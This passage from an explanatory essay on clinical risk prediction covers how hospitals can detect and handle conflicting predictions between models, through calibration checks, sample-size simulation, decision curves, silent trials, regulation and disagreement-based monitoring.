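Lockfisch and colleagues reply that medicine falls under Creel and Hellman's exception. Patients have a right to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment. The researchers argue that a patient can't meaningfully consent to a decision if the reason for it would change unpredictably from one equally valid model to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* adds that medical decisions are often one-off and high-stakes, with no equivalent alternative. A patient with an undetected clot may not get a second chance, whereas a rejected job applicant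 can apply elsewhere.

The argument from consent supports telling patients about the conflict more than it supports removing it. A doctor could explain that one model predicts a 10% risk and another 20%, so that the patient can make an informed choice. The argument from consistent care requires more, because explaining the conflict to patients wouldn't make their care consistent. In the clinic, patients with only feature 1 and patients with only feature 2 have the same 15% risk, yet model A leads to treatment for only the first group. But doctors also differ in their judgements, so a right to consistent care can't require every doctor and every model to reach the same decision. Lockfisch and colleagues leave open how far such a right extends.

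Doctors also have a duty, which employers and lenders usually lack, to act in the interests of the person they are deciding about. That duty may explain the patient's complaint better than arbitrariness does. With a treatment threshold of 15%, the expected benefit and harm of treatment are equal for a patient with a 15% risk, so the arbitrary choice of model A leaves the untreated patient no worse off on average. If the threshold is 12%, the same patient would on balance benefit from treatment. The clinic could have found this out by examining the patients on whom its two models disagreed.

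## Checks before a model is used on patients

A hospital can find many conflicts between models before they affect patient care. The checks below are listed roughly from least to most expensive. If a model fails an early check, the team should fix the problem before going on, because a silent trial of a miscalibrated model can waste months.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
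| 1. Match the outcome, time horizon and input coding | Gaps between models that predict different things or receive different values | A poor outcome definition that both models share |
| 2. Plan the sample size | A dataset too small for the planned method | Bias in the records, however many there are |
| 3. Check calibration, overall and by subgroup | Risks that are too high or too low for a group | Errors that cancel out within a group, and missed diagnoses |
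| 4. Refit the model | Predictions that depend on the training sample or the seed | Errors that every refit makes |
| 5. Compare it with a well-built model from another family | Groups of patients for whom at least one model is wrong | Errors that both models make |
| 6. Review the patients with the largest gaps | Miscoded inputs and facts missing from the records | Which prediction is right for one patient |
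| 7. Validate at another site | Reliance on local patients, equipment or habits | Problems at a third site |
| 8. Run a silent trial | Late or missing data, and changes since training | How clinicians will respond to the predictions |

First, the team can send the same 20 records through both models' software and print the values each model receives after the software converts units and fills in missing results. A creatinine level in the wrong unit will be obvious. The team should also compare the two outcome definitions, including how each model treats patients who leave before follow-up ends. Differences in how models treat these patients probably caused much of the disagreement Li and colleagues found in English cardiovascular records.

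### Planning the sample size

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, describe a method that works for any type of model. It rehearses the planned study on simulated patients, so the researchers know everyone's true risk:

1. List the candidate predictors and any variables needed to compare subgroups.
2. Describe how these variables occur together in patients, ideally from existing or pilot data.
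3. Write down a reference model to serve as the truth, usually a regression based on earlier research.
4. Simulate a population of at least 100,000 patients. The reference model gives each patient's true risk, and a random draw from that risk gives the outcome.
5. Draw a training sample of the planned size in the same way.
6. Build a model on it exactly as planned, including any tuning.
7. Use this model to predict the risk of everyone in the large population.
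8. Compare its performance with the reference model's, overall and in subgroups.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 about 1,000 times.
10. Try other sample sizes and reference models.

Older sample-size formulas mostly aim for good performance on average. But a hospital has only one training dataset, so it also needs to know the assurance, which is the probability that a single dataset of that size will produce a good enough model.

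One possible target is the calibration slope. To calculate it, the researchers fit

log-odds of the outcome = a + slope × log-odds of the predicted risk

A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 they are too timid.

Riley, Whittle and colleagues tried the method on a planned model for complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The model had nine predictors, and 68% of the women had the outcome. An established formula gave a minimum of 456 patients, enough for an average slope of about 0.9 with an ordinary logistic regression. These are the results for other methods with that many patients:

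| Method | Average slope | Chance of a slope of 0.9–1.1 | Chance of a slope of 0.85–1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary ridge regression | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random forest, depth 3 | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, depth 15 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 15 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text gives 0.70 as the Bayesian ridge regression's chance of hitting the narrower range, but according to its table, that figure is for the wider range. The correct figure is 0.50, so a team with the recommended minimum number of patients would have an even chance of missing the narrower range. The team would need about 1,000 patients for a 90% chance of hitting even the wider range.

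Forests and boosting may still be capable of good calibration despite the zeros. The researchers used fixed settings for these methods and simulated outcomes from a logistic regression, which favours other regressions. The shallow forest's slope was also consistently above 1, so recalibration could correct much of the error, although that would require data from additional patients.

A hospital that looked only at how much predictions varied across refits would have preferred the shallow forest to Bayesian ridge regression, even though the forest was less accurate. On average, the middle 95% of the forest's predictions for a patient spanned 21 percentage points, compared with 24 for the regression. But the forest's predictions were 9 points from the true risk on average, compared with 5 for the regression.

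A team that plans to compare two model families can fit both to each simulated sample in step 6 and count the decision flips. This gives the team a rough idea, before it collects any records, of how often the two will conflict at that sample size.

### Calibration in subgroups

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong for a minority of patients. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, and 100 of them have the outcome, so the predicted risk matches the overall rate. If the rate is 9% among the 900 patients born locally and 19% among the 100 born abroad, the model underestimates the second group's risk by almost half.

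With 19 outcomes among 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%, which excludes 10%. With 4 outcomes among 20 patients, it would run from about 6% to 44%, and the team could conclude very little. The hospital should record a subgroup that is too small to check as untested, not as passed.

In their 2025 article on the uncertainty of risk estimates, Riley and colleagues recommend plotting the confidence interval around the calibration curve. In their example, a model predicts the recurrence of breast cancer. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%. Chance could explain the gap, but miscalibration is more likely.

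### The uncertainty of one patient's risk

Refitting the model on bootstrap samples, as in the fourth check, also gives an uncertainty interval for each patient. The same 2025 article argues that models should supply these intervals, even when clinicians act on a single figure. The CRASH calculator already does, and for the hypothetical 54-year-old with a 59% risk of death or severe disability, it gives an interval of 48% to 69%, so the risk is high even at the lower end. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, the prediction would be of little use.

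If there is a decision threshold, the team can calculate the share of refitted models that place a patient on each side of it. Riley and colleagues suggest that a split of, say, 60% below and 40% above might be a reason to get more information, such as another test, before deciding.

Uncertainty can change the decision. In one of their examples, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted regression puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average over its bootstrap refits is 4.7%, because the distribution is skewed. They consider the average more accurate, and under that estimate he would not want the biopsy.

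Patient groups told the researchers that they would generally want to know how uncertain their own predictions were. However, Riley and colleagues don't recommend telling every patient by default, since an uncertainty interval can be hard to understand and may cause anxiety. Its meaning also depends on the person. An interval of 0.1% to 10% for prostate cancer might reassure a frail man of 85 but worry a healthy man of 40.

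These intervals cover only the variation within one method. A neural network's prediction can lie well outside the forest's interval, so the fourth check doesn't replace the fifth.

### Effective sample size

A number of people may be easier to understand than an interval. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, define a patient's effective sample size as the number of similar patients whose observed outcome rate would be as precise as the model's prediction. If p̂ is the predicted risk and Var(p̂) is its variance across refits, the effective sample size is

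N* = p̂(1 − p̂) / Var(p̂)

For a predicted risk of 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across refits, N* is 0.09 / 0.0009 = 100. A doctor could tell the patient that the 10% estimate is effectively based on 100 people like them.

Thomassen and colleagues trained five types of model on 23,034 American patients from the GUSTO-I heart attack trial. On patients from other countries, the models' C statistics were all 0.82 or 0.83, but their effective sample sizes differed greatly.

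| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

Even with so much data, the logistic regression's prediction for one patient was worth only 12 similar people.

The researchers call the forest's median effective sample size of 4 alarmingly low, but it is probably low partly because of how they calculated it. They estimated effective sample sizes for the same patients they had trained the models on, and simulated new outcomes for these patients before each refit. Deep trees partly repeat the outcomes of the patients they were trained on. If a patient's own outcome makes up half of the prediction, the variance is at least a quarter of p(1 − p), so the effective sample size can't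 exceed 4, however large the dataset. New patients' outcomes are not in the training data, so the forest's effective sample size for them may be much higher.

A model can have a large effective sample size and still be inaccurate, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct. In the 400-patient clinic, a model that gives everyone the average risk of 15% has an effective sample size of 400 for every patient. Model A, which uses one feature, has 200. The model that uses both features has only 100, but it is the only one of the three that matches the observed rate for every profile.

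### Decision curves and acceptance limits

How much disagreement a hospital can accept depends on what happens to the patients. Decision curve analysis puts the benefits and harms on one scale. If a model flags TP patients with the outcome and FP patients without it, out of n patients, its net benefit at a decision threshold t is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of one unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of one correct treatment. At a 10% threshold, it is 1/9. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody. At thresholds where the model's curve falls below either of these, the hospital would do better without the model.

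The clot data show how much this can matter. Using the estimated numbers of patients below the 2% threshold, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is roughly:

| Policy | Net benefit, in correctly scanned patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Scan by logistic regression | 173 |
| Scan everyone | 172 |
| Scan by neural network | 151 |
| Scan by random forest | 149 |

The network and the regression have the same AUC, but using the network would be considerably worse than scanning everyone, unless its published figures contain an error.

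Net benefit can also make a poor model look good. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, the threshold was 50% and 68% of women had the outcome, so treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.41 for the reference model. An ordinary ridge regression trained on only 75 women achieved 92.5% of the reference model's net benefit on average, but treating everyone without a model would have achieved 88%.

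When two models conflict, the difference in their net benefit comes entirely from the decision flips, because every other patient gets the same treatment under both. In an invented example, a hospital tests a forest and a network on 10,000 patients with a 10% threshold:

- The forest alone flags 250 patients, of whom 40 (16%) have the outcome. Treating them is worth 40 − 210/9, or about 17 correct treatments.
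- The network alone flags 150 patients, of whom 9 (6%) have the outcome. Treating them is worth 9 − 141/9, or about −7.

The forest is therefore better by about 23 correct treatments per 10,000 patients. The evidence is fairly strong for the first group but less certain for the second, since 9 outcomes among 150 patients could easily occur if the true rate were 10%. If both groups had rates near 10%, neither model would be clearly better and the flips would do little harm on average.

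The same reasoning gives an acceptance limit. If the treatment threshold is t, treating a patient whose true risk is p is worth (p − t)/(1 − t) correct treatments, so the wrong decision loses |p − t|/(1 − t). Suppose the clinicians will accept a loss of at most one correct treatment per 1,000 patients, and the two models conflict on 40 of those patients. If the true risks of those 40 are 2 percentage points from a 10% threshold, the wrong decision for all of them would lose 40 × 0.02/0.9, or about 0.9 correct treatments, which is just within the limit. If their risks are 10 points away, the loss would be about 4.4, which is over the limit.

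A limit on only the number of flips would not distinguish between these two situations. The hospital should also set a limit for each important subgroup, because a small average loss can fall almost entirely on a few patients.

### Whether every model needs a rival

Researchers disagree about how often the fifth check is necessary. Yusufujiang and colleagues don't recommend comparing several models for every prediction task, but Li and colleagues call for routinely checking consistency within and between models before clinical use.

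There are good reasons to limit the number of models compared. Each extra model needs its own tuning, calibration and refits. If an added model is badly built, its disagreements with the others mostly reflect its own faults, as happened with the miscalibrated support vector machine in the ovarian tumour study. If the hospital has only a few hundred patients, refits of a single method may already disagree so often that adding a second type of model reveals little more.

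A single careful comparison of two independently trained models on the same patients takes much less effort than a silent trial, and it can point to errors that an overall calibration curve hides. If the hospital plans to use a random forest or a neural network, a logistic regression with reasonable nonlinear terms and interactions is an easy second model to build. The comparison seems worthwhile whenever the hospital will give or withhold care based on a fixed risk threshold. It matters less when clinicians use the predicted risk as one rough guide among several.

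### Reviewing the patients with the largest gaps

If the team sorts patients by the gap between the models' predictions in percentage points, hardly any low-risk patients will be near the top of the list, although they matter most when the threshold is 2%. The team should therefore include the patients with the largest gaps in log-odds and a random sample of those the models place on opposite sides of the threshold. It should also include some patients on whom the models agree, since errors the models share can only be found among them.

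Two clinicians can then read each full record without seeing the predictions or the outcome. They note anything that affects the patient's risk, and the team compares these notes with the values the models received. In the aneurysm study, such a comparison would have shown that the case descriptions left out diagnoses such as dementia.

The review is useful when the same cause appears repeatedly, for example when a missing blood result has been stored as zero. It can't settle which model was right about a single patient. Clinicians who know that the models disagreed on a case may also look harder for problems in it. Mixing in cases where the models agreed, without labelling which are which, reduces this bias.

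### Another site

Another hospital will have different patients, equipment and record-keeping. Models often keep most of their ability to rank patients there but lose calibration. Adjusting the constant b₀ to the local outcome rate can remove much of the calibration error, so the team should test the model before and after this adjustment.

Running the rival model at the second site as well takes little extra work. If the two models disagree on 4% of patients at the first site and 12% at the second, at least one of them is performing badly on the new patients, and the cases where they disagree show where to look for errors. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar increase in disagreement on photographs from a new type of camera, even between networks that differed only in their random seed.

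A model's success at one outside hospital is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* for local evaluation, in which each hospital gathers evidence on its own patients. They present CANAIRI, an international collaboration on silent trials.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients in its intended setting, but clinicians don't see the predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this stage to check calibration, subgroup performance, and practical matters that can't be learned from old records: whether the inputs are available when needed, how long a prediction takes, and how often a patient is unlike any in the training data.

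*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays month by month. Hiding them mattered because a doctor who sees a prediction of a short stay may plan an early discharge and make the prediction come true.

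The researchers tested only their best-performing model in this way, and measured its accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity). None of these metrics reflects calibration. Running a second model silently on the same admissions would have shown how often the choice of model changed the prediction. If the two models had disagreed on 4% of admissions, for example, there would have been about 42 disagreements, enough to estimate the rate to within about a percentage point but too few to tell which model was better.

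Even a silent trial can have a misleading outcome measure. *The silent trial* tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys on ultrasound scans, and counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery. The paper acknowledges that surgery also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. Two models that both learned to predict surgeons' decisions could agree with each other and with this outcome, and still be wrong about whether the kidney is blocked.

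Waiting isn't practical for an outcome that takes years, such as a heart attack within ten years. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. This shortens the trial, but the result then depends on how strong the correlation is.

There is no standard way to run silent trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found huge variation in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. The review also notes that silent trials have received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical studies.

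A silent trial also can't show whether the model helps patients, since nobody acts on its predictions. Testing that requires a study in which clinicians see them, ideally a randomised trial comparing care with and without the model.

### Reporting standards and regulation

As of December 2026, none of the main standards or laws requires developers to compare individual predictions across model families.

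TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it justify their sample size and report performance, including in key subgroups. They report comparisons between models only if their study made any. Thomassen and colleagues point out that the checklist also mentions reporting the uncertainty of individual predictions, although few studies report it.

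PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction model studies. It covers the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. In their 2025 article on uncertainty, Riley and colleagues argue that a model with very uncertain predictions should be rated at high risk of bias under the original PROBAST, especially if nobody has validated it well elsewhere. A reviewer could make the same argument about a model whose predictions conflict with those of an equally good model, but PROBAST+AI doesn't require a comparison with a second model.

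In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but not every risk calculator does. The most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft from January 2025 that covers testing, subgroup performance and monitoring after launch. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, which means the agency will publish it if resources allow. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was still among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

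Two parts of the US system do involve comparison. First, many devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but this doesn't generally involve running both on the same patients. Second, under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can obtain approval in advance for planned changes, such as retraining. The FDA asks for a comparison of the changed device with the original, which a maker could pass by showing similar overall accuracy. Counting the patients whose classification changes would be a stricter test, because an update can reclassify many patients without changing overall accuracy.

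The EU AI Act will treat many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, allow human oversight and monitor the devices after launch. The Act doesn't define robustness as agreement with other models. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

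### Monitoring through disagreement after launch

Once a model is in use, its accuracy can fall because patients, tests or treatments change. Outcomes may not be known for months or years, but the hospital can measure disagreement between models immediately. If two models that used to agree start to conflict, the current patients may differ from those in the models' training data.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into an alarm called D3M. It compares a neural network with sampled versions of itself:

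1. Train a network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
2. Take a batch of held-out patients from the original population. Sample many versions of the network and record the highest rate at which any version conflicts with the network's average prediction.
3. Repeat this for many batches to learn how high the rate normally goes.
4. After launch, calculate the same figure for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the original values.

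The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, using a network that predicted death within 14 days. They trained the network on patients admitted before 2018 and applied it to later admissions in half-year blocks. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. They then trained a network only on adults aged 18 to 52 and gave it increasing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change. All the other methods they tried also detected it, so this test shows that D3M works but not that it is better than simpler methods. Few hospitals would see such an extreme change in their patients' ages.

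D3M often missed drops in performance when batches were small. On a separate heart disease dataset with a known drop, it detected the drop in 38% of tests with batches of 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The results also varied widely between training runs.

D3M's disagreement rate is partly due to chance, because the method draws each version's yes/no answer at random from its predicted probabilities. If every version gives a patient a 30% risk, some of their answers will still be yes. More patients with risks near 50% could therefore raise the rate even if all versions predict the same risk for each patient.

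A hospital that already has a forest and a network could monitor their flip rate instead, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose the two models conflict on 4% of patients at launch. With 1,000 patients a month, chance alone would push the rate above about 5.2% only once in 40 months. That limit would rise to about 7.8% with 100 patients a month, so the hospital would miss smaller changes.

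Monitoring disagreement would miss some serious failures. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting blood urea nitrogen in mmol/L, while both models expect mg/dL. A value of 40 becomes about 14, well within the range of the training data. Both models would treat the patient as having healthy kidneys and would probably agree. Checking the average level would reveal the error on the first day. The opposite mistake would nearly triple the values and push many of them above the training range, where a forest and a network tend to disagree.

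Disagreement also can't reveal a change in outcomes when the inputs stay the same. If a new treatment halves the death rate, both models will keep making the same predictions, which will now be twice as high as they should be. The hospital therefore has to collect outcomes and repeat the calibration check at regular intervals, even when the flip rate is steady.
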